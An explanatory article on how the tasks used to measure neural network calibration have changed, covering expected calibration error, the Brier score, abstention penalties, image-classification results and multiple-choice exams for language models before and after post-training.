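# How the tasks used to test neural network calibration have changed

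## What a calibration test consists of

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often the model is right at that confidence. Confidence means the probability a model gives, by whatever method, that its answer is correct. If a well-calibrated neural network labels a thousand photographs with 80% confidence each, about 800 of the labels should be correct. If only 600 are correct, the network is overconfident, and if 950 are, it is underconfident. Calibration matters because people use confidence to decide when to step in. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a clinic that passes low-confidence images to a physician, who would therefore not see the model's confident mistakes.

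Researchers have tested calibration on very different tasks. The best-known early results for modern networks came from sorting images into a fixed list of categories. Later tests used multiple-choice exams, then factual questions without answer options, then sets of short questions in which "I don't know" is scored separately from a wrong answer. Calibration figures from different tasks are hard to compare, for reasons that are easiest to see in a much older case, the weather forecast.

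### The weather forecaster

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for the other percentages the forecaster uses. A single day isn't enough to judge a forecast. If the forecast is 80% and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good, because it gave a 20% chance of no rain.

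Meteorologists made this kind of comparison long before Dawid's definition. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 in which Cleve Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were a little low. It followed 7 (23%) of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, so those were about right.

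Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the same condition for a network that picks one label from many. Let Ŷ be the label the network picks, Y the true label and P̂ the network's confidence. Perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A network meets the condition if, among the cases where its confidence is p, a fraction p of its predicted labels are correct. The condition covers only the label the network ranks highest. A network that gives 70% to "cat", 20% to "dog" and 10% to "fox" passes if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, even if the 20% and the 10% are badly wrong. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that this is a much weaker requirement than calibration of the whole set of probabilities, and that later researchers have not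 always noticed the difference.

### The four parts of a test

Every calibration test needs a question, a set of possible answers, a source for the confidence, and a rule for grading the answer. For a weather forecaster, the question might be whether it will rain in Denver tomorrow. The possible answers are rain and no rain, the confidence is the forecaster's degree of belief, and the rule is to check a rain gauge. There is little dispute about these parts in forecasting, but the designers of a neural network test have to choose each one, and the tasks differ in those choices.

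The possible answers can be a closed list, such as a thousand image categories or the letters A to D, or any text. Free text is harder to grade because a reply can be partly right or deliberately vague. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as replies to a question about a date. The vague reply may be more honest, but a grader looking for a day and a month will mark it wrong.

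A tester can get a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes or from what it writes. An image classifier computes a probability for every label on its list, and its confidence is the largest of these. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, which are easy to convert into confidence only when the answer is a single letter or word. Otherwise, the tester can ask the model to write a percentage (stated confidence), or ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer (answer frequency). The three methods can give different results for the same model and question.

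The model's stage of training also matters. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, often with human feedback or rewards.

The grading rule determines which replies count as correct and how many points each kind of reply earns. For short factual answers, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) counts a reply as correct if, after some tidying of the text, it exactly matches one of the accepted forms of the reference answer, and counts an empty reply as an error. Grading mistakes affect the measured calibration. For example, if a model is perfectly calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. If the grader wrongly rejects one in ten of those correct answers, the measured accuracy drops to 81% and the model looks overconfident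 by nine points.

### Measuring the gap

Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so a test will rarely contain enough answers at exactly 83.7% to check that value. The usual way round this is to sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Guo and colleagues measured miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), a formula dating from 2015:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

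Here n is the number of answers, M is the number of bins, and |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m. For each bin, acc is the share of answers that are correct and conf is the average confidence. The ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, four with 95% confidence and six with 60% confidence, and gets three right in each group.

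| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 |
| 60% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14. On average this model's confidence is 14 percentage points away from its accuracy.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and a point or bar for each bin. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The ten answers give one point at (95%, 75%) and another at (60%, 50%), both below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. The diagram can mislead because, as Guo and colleagues note, it doesn't show how many answers each bin holds. In Hallenbeck's table, the bins for 80–89% and for 90% and above hold only one forecast each. It rained both times, so a diagram of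 the table would show both bins at 100% accuracy.

The choice of bins also affects the ECE. If a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 50%, and both halves are right 70% of the time, the ECE with two bins is 0.20. With one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. Very narrow bins hold too few answers to measure accuracy reliably. Minderer and colleagues warn that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased and that many variants are in use. They used 100 bins with equal numbers of answers, whereas Guo and colleagues defined the measure with bins of equal width. Two published ECE figures are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same binning, and even then small differences may not be reliable.

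### Calibrated and useless

A model can have a low ECE and still be poor. Dawid noted that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day, whatever the season, is well calibrated but provides no information about tomorrow in particular. Similarly, six of the ten answers above were correct, so if the model reported 60% confidence for all ten, they would fall into one bin with 60% accuracy, and the ECE would drop from 0.14 to zero. The answers would be no better, and the confidence scores would be less informative. The original scores were too high, but they separated a group that was right 75% of the time from a group that was right half the time.

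A model's accuracy, calibration and discrimination can vary separately. Accuracy is how often the model is right, and calibration is whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Whether its confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones is often called discrimination. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating* (2022), use two rain forecasters to separate calibration from discrimination. In their example, it rains only on odd days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while the other gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

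A model's accuracy also doesn't determine its calibration. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence, which has no calibration error. A model that is always right and always reports 0% confidence has the largest possible error. The paper rejects calibration error as a measure of hallucination, meaning plausible falsehoods presented as fact, because the first model would have no calibration error even though it produced only hallucinations.

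The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), takes both calibration and discrimination into account. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. If a model estimates its chance of being right as q and reports r, its expected score by that estimate is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when r equals q. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) call a rule that rewards honest reporting in this way strictly proper.

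On the ten answers, reporting 60% throughout gives a Brier score of 0.240. Reporting 75% for the better group and 50% for the other gives 0.225. Both have an ECE of zero, but the second has a better (lower) Brier score because it carries more information. The original overconfident model scores 0.247, slightly worse than reporting 60% throughout, because on these numbers its overconfidence raises the score by more than its ability to distinguish the two groups lowers it.

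### When the model may decline to answer

Brier's formula came from a practical worry that forecasters who knew how their superiors would score them could start "playing the system" and forecast whatever scored best. Brier wrote that a sound method "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". The same worry applies to language models once a test lets them abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Unlike a forecaster, who has to give a probability for every day, a model that can abstain has to use its confidence to decide whether to answer, and the points for each outcome determine which choice scores better.

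Most tests use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a school exam on which a blank earns nothing, so an unsure student does best to guess. Their *Nature* paper proves that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes. An abstention scores zero, but if there are finitely many possible answers and one of them must be correct, at least one has a chance above zero of being correct, so giving it has an expected score above zero. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of about 1/365 of a point. Whether this incentive to guess also explains why trained models hallucinate is a separate and disputed question.

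The old remedy is an error penalty, written L: a wrong answer costs L points while an abstention still scores zero. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

$$p - L(1 - p) = p(1 + L) - L.$$

Abstaining scores zero. Answering is therefore the better choice when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which is to say when

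$$p > \frac{L}{1 + L}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. Kalai and colleagues ran their experiments with four penalties. The last column below adds the average score, under each penalty, for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Error penalty L | Break-even confidence | Average score for answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
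| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With L = 0 the rule is binary grading again, and any chance at all is worth taking.

The same rule can take several forms. Giving 75% credit for "I don't know" and zero for an error creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* starts from the threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15, a mistake loses 0.85 and an abstention scores zero. This is a penalty of about 5.7 when rescaled so that a correct answer earns 1. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that look up documents before they answer, sets the penalty at 4, so the break-even point is 80%. Silva Filho and colleagues also get 80%, for a classifier whose false alarms are penalised four times as heavily as its misses. The rule is not specific to language models, and choosing L means judging how bad a mistake is.

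The derivation's weak spot is that p is the true chance of being right, while the model can act only on its confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* states that the rule gives an incentive but does not ensure that the model can estimate its chance of success accurately. In the earlier example, the model gave four answers with 95% confidence and three were right. Under a penalty of 9, the break-even point is 90%, so a model that acts on its confidence answers all four and scores 3 − 9 = −6. Abstaining on all four would have scored zero.

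Calibration alone does not guarantee a good score either. With a penalty of 2 points for a wrong answer, the break-even confidence is 67%. The version that reports 60% for every question abstains on all ten and scores zero. The version that reports 75% for some questions and 50% for the rest answers only the four at 75%, gets three right and one wrong, and scores one point.

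## Image classification with a fixed list of labels

An image classifier must assign every picture one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs 32 pixels wide, has ten labels: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. ImageNet, the set researchers use most, has a thousand.

### From picture to confidence

The network first computes a score, or logit, for every label. Logits can be any number, so a formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. If z_k is the logit for label k, the confidence is the largest of these probabilities:

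$$\hat{P} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the list has only three labels, and the logits are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "frog". The softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%, so the network answers "cat" with 67% confidence. A program then counts the answer as correct if "cat" matches the label stored with the picture, without anyone looking at the picture again.

A fixed list of labels is convenient for calibration research. The network gives a confidence with every answer, with no extra computation, and a computer can grade tens of thousands of answers without interpreting them. Researchers can also share a network's saved logits, so that others can study its calibration without running the network.

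### The 2017 results

In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-way choices. Guo and colleagues showed that this was no longer true of the much larger networks of the 2010s. They tested networks on six image datasets and four text datasets. In the text tasks, as in the image tasks, the network chose from a fixed list of labels, either for the topic of a news article or for the rating of a film review.

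The table gives some of their results, with ECE computed over 15 bins. The number after a network's name is its number of layers.

| Data set | Labels on the list | Network | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | LeNet-5 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
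| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Birds (species) | 200 | ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| Cars (make, model and year) | 196 | ResNet-50 | 4.30% | 2.35% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | ResNet-152 | 0.44% | 0.17% |
| 20 News (articles) | 20 | DAN-3 | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters (articles) | 8 | DAN-3 | 0.85% | 0.91% |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 2 | TreeLSTM | 6.63% | 1.84% |
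| Film reviews, five grades | 5 | TreeLSTM | 6.71% | 2.56% |

The contrast is clearest on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a small design from 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature. The researcher chooses the T that makes the probabilities best fit a separate set of labelled images. With T = 2, the probability of "cat" in the example above drops from 67% to 51%, but "cat" is still the top label, so the network's accuracy doesn't change.

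Fitting that single number removed most of the error on most of the datasets. The exceptions matter little. On Reuters, for example, the ECE was already below 1% and the network made few mistakes. More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which fits about 10,000 numbers on CIFAR-100, raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49% because it overfitted the 5,000 images set aside for fitting.

Guo and colleagues also proposed that the overconfidence comes from training, which pushes a network to give the stored label as high a probability as possible. Once the network gets nearly all its training images right, it can still improve its training score by raising its confidence. It is then too confident on new images, where it makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, as did networks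 with a weaker penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these features cause miscalibration.

### Distorted images

The test images in these experiments came from the same source as the training images, but a deployed network also receives blurred, badly lit or otherwise unusual pictures. To test networks on such pictures, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as Gaussian blur, to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at five intensities each. This gave 80 distorted versions of each test set, all with the original labels.

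The study compared a plain network with several methods meant to improve its probabilities. One was temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted to undistorted images. Another was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the results of many runs. The ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the ECE across the distorted versions. The worst quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

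| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped on distorted images, but much less than on clean ones. A temperature that suits clean images is too low for badly distorted ones, on which the network is wrong far more often. Ensembles did best on distorted images, and five networks were enough to get most of their advantage. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on ordinary test images does not usually carry over to shifted images, which differ systematically from the training images.

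### Newer networks

The finding that larger and more accurate networks are worse calibrated did not hold for later networks. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families on 79 ImageNet-scale image sets. The sets included distorted photographs, drawings and cartoons of ImageNet objects, and pictures chosen because an older network had misclassified them. On ordinary ImageNet images, two Vision Transformers, a design that came from language processing, had ECEs of 1.0% and 1.7%. The second misclassified only 11.8% of the images. Both ECEs are far below the 5.48% for ResNet-152, even allowing for the different binning.

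Within most families, the larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images, but they were better calibrated on heavily distorted ones. The amount of training data didn't explain the differences between families. One ResNet-based model had almost the same ECE after temperature scaling (about 1.8%) whether it was first trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that network design matters more.

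They also partly disagreed with Ovadia and colleagues, finding that the families of networks that were best calibrated on ordinary images tended to be the best calibrated on shifted images too. The two results are compatible, since the earlier study compared ways of correcting a given network and the later one compared different networks. Within one family, whether more accurate models had higher or lower ECE depended on the number of bins. Noise from sparsely filled bins inflates the ECE more for less accurate models.

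*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer image models were underconfident on ImageNet, unlike the overconfident networks of 2017. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling corrected more of ConvNeXt's error, lowering its ECE to 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for the Vision Transformer.

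The newer models' ECE fell as images became more distorted. Minderer and colleagues had already seen this pattern in an underconfident model and warned against reading it as robustness. Distortion lowers accuracy more than confidence, so if confidence starts out too low, accuracy falls towards it and the gap closes for a while. Such a model is biased towards a certain level of difficulty and is badly calibrated on easy images. Correcting it for easy images can make its calibration worse on hard ones. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another of the three newer models, by 3.4 percentage points at the highest level of distortion.

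Hekler and colleagues then tested models on four medical datasets, including chest X-rays and breast ultrasound, and the ImageNet pattern did not hold. More accurate models were again better calibrated, and convolutional networks, the older design, did better than transformers on both measures. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, objected to any use of artificial distortions, because results on them may not hold for realistic changes. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a different mammography scanner or a different location for wildlife cameras. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Methods that improved calibration on shifted images often made it worse on ordinary ones.

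### Errors in the stored labels

All of these figures depend on the stored labels being correct. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet images that most of these studies use for testing. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing on the list of labels. One photograph of a desk is labelled "computer mouse", although it also shows a keyboard and a mobile phone. If a network answers "computer keyboard" with 90% confidence, the test counts this as a confident mistake, even though the answer is reasonable. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), a calibration paper that uses ImageNet, gives the example of a digital watch labelled "stopwatch".

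The effect on measured calibration is hard to predict. People collected the training labels in much the same way, so networks may learn the same labelling habits and appear well calibrated when scored against the labels, even if their confidence is a poor guide to whether they have correctly identified what the pictures show. Conventionally trained classifiers were up to 1.2 percentage points more accurate on the new labels, which accept any valid answer. This change is small, but the differences between the best-calibrated models are also small. Distorted versions of ImageNet have the same problem because they reuse its images and labels.

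### What a fixed list leaves out

A softmax classifier cannot assign any probability to "something else", even for the 3.8% of images that show nothing on the list, because the probabilities of the listed labels always add up to one. Ovadia and colleagues tested this case deliberately, for example by showing house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. No answer could be correct, so they could not compute an ECE and reported only the networks' confidence. In a simpler experiment with networks trained only on digits, most methods gave high confidence to pictures that were not digits. The researchers also tested classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, using sequences from those classes and sixty others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

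In these tasks the network always gives an answer, so only the user can decide to abstain. Minderer and colleagues considered a user who rejects the network's answer when its confidence is low and incurs a fixed penalty each time. They compared two models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model led to a lower total penalty unless the user rejected more than about 70% of the answers. This is a useful test of the confidence scores.

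Models that write text can give answers that are not on a fixed list of labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave ImageNet pictures to language models that accept images and posed the question in several ways. In one version, the prompt contained all thousand labels and told the model to choose one, but some replies were still not on the list. The researchers first marked these replies wrong, then tried replacing each with the listed label closest in meaning. In another version, the model described the picture without seeing a list, and the researchers matched its reply to the closest label. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the original ImageNet labels.

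| Model | List given, other replies wrong | List given, other replies matched | No list, replies matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

The study measured accuracy, not calibration. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the same pictures varied by almost 19 percentage points depending on the question format and grading method. Its calibration error would have changed too, unless its confidence changed to match. When the study graded against corrected labels, it counted every answer as right for the 1,345 pictures that showed nothing on the list.

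### Image sets in 2025 and 2026

Calibration researchers still regularly use image sets, mostly to test methods that correct a trained network's probabilities. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares dozens of such methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. Only 41 of the experiments use images, from CIFAR, ImageNet, SVHN, Birds and several medical sets, and the rest use tabular data. The benchmark uses only stored predictions, some released in 2019, so it does not run any networks on the images. The paper leaves language models for later work.

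Berta and colleagues rank methods by how much they improve the Brier score rather than the ECE, because a method can lower the ECE by discarding information. On the image sets with more than two labels, other than ImageNet, the best method was a version of matrix scaling with penalties that keep it from overfitting. It beat about 95% of the other methods on average, although matrix scaling had failed badly in 2017.

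Individual papers stay closer to the 2017 test setup. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) uses stored ImageNet logits from ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 and a 15-bin ECE. *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026) also uses ResNet-152 on ImageNet, and reports an ECE of 12.80% before temperature scaling and 3.97% after. Both figures are more than double those Guo and colleagues reported for a network of the same name. The most likely reason is that the two networks have the same design but were trained differently, so the ECE before temperature scaling can vary between papers even on this standard test.

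A second line of work asks models that read both images and text to state their confidence in words. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give one confidence score for what it sees and another for its reasoning, and combines them so that a low score for either lowers the result. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, degraded 100 photographs of food and asked two small models to name each dish from four options. One model, Qwen2-VL-2B, was right on 99% of the clean photographs and 22% of the darkest ones, about the 25% expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% throughout.

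Ferdous also recorded the probability that the model computed for the words of its answer, and argues that it predicts mistakes better than the model's stated confidence. The evidence is weak, since the model made only one mistake on the clean photographs. Under strong glare, where the model made 13 mistakes, the computed probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence did. In the darkest photographs, where it made 78 mistakes, neither was very useful. Ferdous points out that the test cannot record a refusal, even when the photograph is too dark to make out, because the model must choose one of four options.

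## Multiple-choice exams

A language model has no fixed list of labels, but a multiple-choice exam provides one. If the prompt contains a question and four lettered options, researchers can treat the model as a classifier with the labels A, B, C and D. They can then measure its calibration with the methods used for image classifiers, including ECE and reliability diagrams, with hardly any change.

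### From letters to confidence

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The tester ends the prompt with "Answer:" and reads off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token.

Suppose the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 6%, 72%, 9% and 3%. The other 10% goes to tokens that don't answer in the expected form, such as "The". Dividing each of the four probabilities by their sum, 90%, gives 6.7%, 80%, 10% and 3.3%. The model's answer is therefore B with 80% confidence, and a program checks B against the exam's answer key.

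*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) used token probabilities to test GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and describes the results as relative probabilities of the possible answers. These always add up to one, like an image classifier's probabilities, so they cannot show that the model finds all four options unlikely.

### GPT-3 on 57 subjects

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the best-known exam of this kind, as a test of general knowledge. Students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice material for American medical licensing exams. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks and colleagues used multiple choice because free text is hard to grade.

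"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, with five solved examples in the prompt (few-shot) and with none (zero-shot). For each subject, the paper compared the model's average confidence with its accuracy.

| | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over the whole exam | 37.7% | 43.9% |
| Largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any subject | 24 points | 14 points |
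| Correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Random guessing would score 25%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%. GPT-3 scored far below expert level, and its confidence only roughly matched its accuracy across subjects. The solved examples improved both its accuracy and the match between confidence and accuracy.

Some of the gaps could be due to chance. The smallest subjects have 100 test questions, so a gap of 10 points in one or two of them would not be surprising even for a well-calibrated model. A gap of 24 points is too large to be explained by chance. Comparing averages can also hide miscalibration within a subject, as an ECE with a single bin does.

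Many of GPT-3's confident mistakes were correct answers to slightly different questions. When asked how many chromosomes all human somatic cells contain, it chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, or 23 pairs. GPT-3 could make this mistake only because 23 was one of the options, so a model's confidence on an exam depends partly on which wrong options the examiner included.

### Model size, question format and "none of the above"

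Two years later, newer base models were much better calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four of Anthropic's models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). They used the multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-bench collection, along with MMLU and three other sets, including TruthfulQA, whose wrong options include popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and the largest model was well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were difficult for it.

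These results don't directly contradict those for GPT-3, because Kadavath and colleagues tested different models and pooled the answers from all MMLU subjects before sorting them into bins. Pooling can hide calibration errors in individual subjects. If a model gives 70% confidence on every question in two equally large subjects, and is right 60% of the time in one and 80% in the other, it looks perfectly calibrated in the pooled results.

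The good results also depended on the question format. Calibration was better with lettered options than in BIG-bench's default format, where the options have no letters and the model must write out the full text of its choice. Kadavath and colleagues expected letters to help because each is a single token. They stressed that the model has to see the options before choosing. Otherwise, it divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Adding five solved examples to the prompt improved calibration further.

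A model can do well on such an exam by judging which option is best, without judging whether any option is correct. To test whether models could also judge correctness, the researchers replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". On MMLU, this made "none of the above" the right answer whenever the original option D had been right. Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and showing it twenty solved examples didn't help.

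The models did better when they judged one answer at a time. The researchers paired each question with either its correct answer or a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked the models whether that answer was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. So its trouble with "none of the above" was probably not a general inability to judge an option on its own. The true-or-false test was easier in one respect, however, because a randomly chosen wrong option may be easy to reject. The same paper extends the method to answers the model wrote itself.

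### Calibration as a standard metric

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, made calibration one of its standard metrics. The project tested 30 models and reported a ten-bin ECE alongside accuracy, robustness, fairness and running time. In an example of its output, a model has an accuracy of 0.571 and an ECE of 0.221.

The practice did not become widespread. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that researchers mostly do not measure calibration, and argues that standard training will keep damaging it until they do.

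### Before and after post-training

The most widely reproduced evidence that post-training can damage calibration is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), both based on the same subset of MMLU. The base model's points lay almost on the diagonal, and its ECE was 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high.

OpenAI's figures are not comparable with most others because they count all four options, while a standard ECE counts only the option the model chose. Suppose a model always gives 90% to its chosen option and 3.3% to each of the others, but its choice is right only 70% of the time. The standard ECE is 0.20. If the correct answer is otherwise equally likely to be any of the remaining three, each of those is right 10% of the time, a gap of about 6.7 points. Counting all four options gives

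$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.20) + \tfrac{3}{4}(0.067) = 0.10,$$

which is half the standard figure. If GPT-4's errors followed the same pattern, its ECE after post-training would be about 0.15 by the standard method. The tenfold increase is still informative, since OpenAI measured both versions in the same way.

The base model's good calibration is unsurprising, because pretraining scores a model on the probability it gave to the token that came next, and the score is best on average when the probabilities match the real frequencies. Some post-training uses other objectives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, rewards replies that people prefer, and a model can get more reward by concentrating its probability on one kind of reply.

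*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on human preferences tend to put nearly all their probability on one option in an exam question, whether or not it is correct. The chat format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites an experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which assistants were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

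Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes the harm to instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies to instructions. Adding RLHF afterwards made little difference. Two later papers suggest the opposite. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B on free-text answers. The base model and a version trained only on example replies were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

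*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same data using three methods: imitation of correct answers, reinforcement learning and DPO. Imitation gave the best calibration, with an average ECE of 0.034 over seven tasks. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the paper concludes that imitation can restore calibration lost in that earlier training. Reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose.

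Different training examples may explain the disagreement. Imitation brings a model's probabilities into line with its examples, and in the 2026 experiment the examples covered the same seven tasks as the test. The 2023 study used general instructions with machine-written replies, and found that synthetic examples with an unsuitable distribution did more harm. A model trained on such examples could be well calibrated on them but badly calibrated on an exam.

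Miscalibration after RLHF is sometimes easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that one of their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the options, so the training had left the model's ranking of them intact and only made it too confident. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that temperature scaling cannot correct.

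Not every test shows a post-trained model doing badly. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of the US medical licensing exam questions on which its average confidence was 96%. GPT-3.5 correctly answered only 55% of the questions on which it had similar confidence. The researchers could make this comparison only because the questions had options for the models to score.

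### The same questions without options

A model that is well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam may be poorly calibrated without the options. For example, a model might take a test of 100 questions with four options each. It answers 60 correctly with 100% confidence. On the other 40, it can't tell which option is right, so it gives each one 25% and picks at random. About 10 of these guesses will be right, so the model scores about 70% and is perfectly calibrated.

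If the model gets the same questions without options and can still produce the 60 answers it knows, it has to invent a name, date or number for the rest. Almost every one of these guesses will be wrong, so its calibration depends on whether its confidence in them falls too.

| Version of the test | Score | Confidence in the 40 guesses | Share of guesses correct | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 70% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
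| No options, same confidence | 60% | 25% | about 0% | 0.10 |
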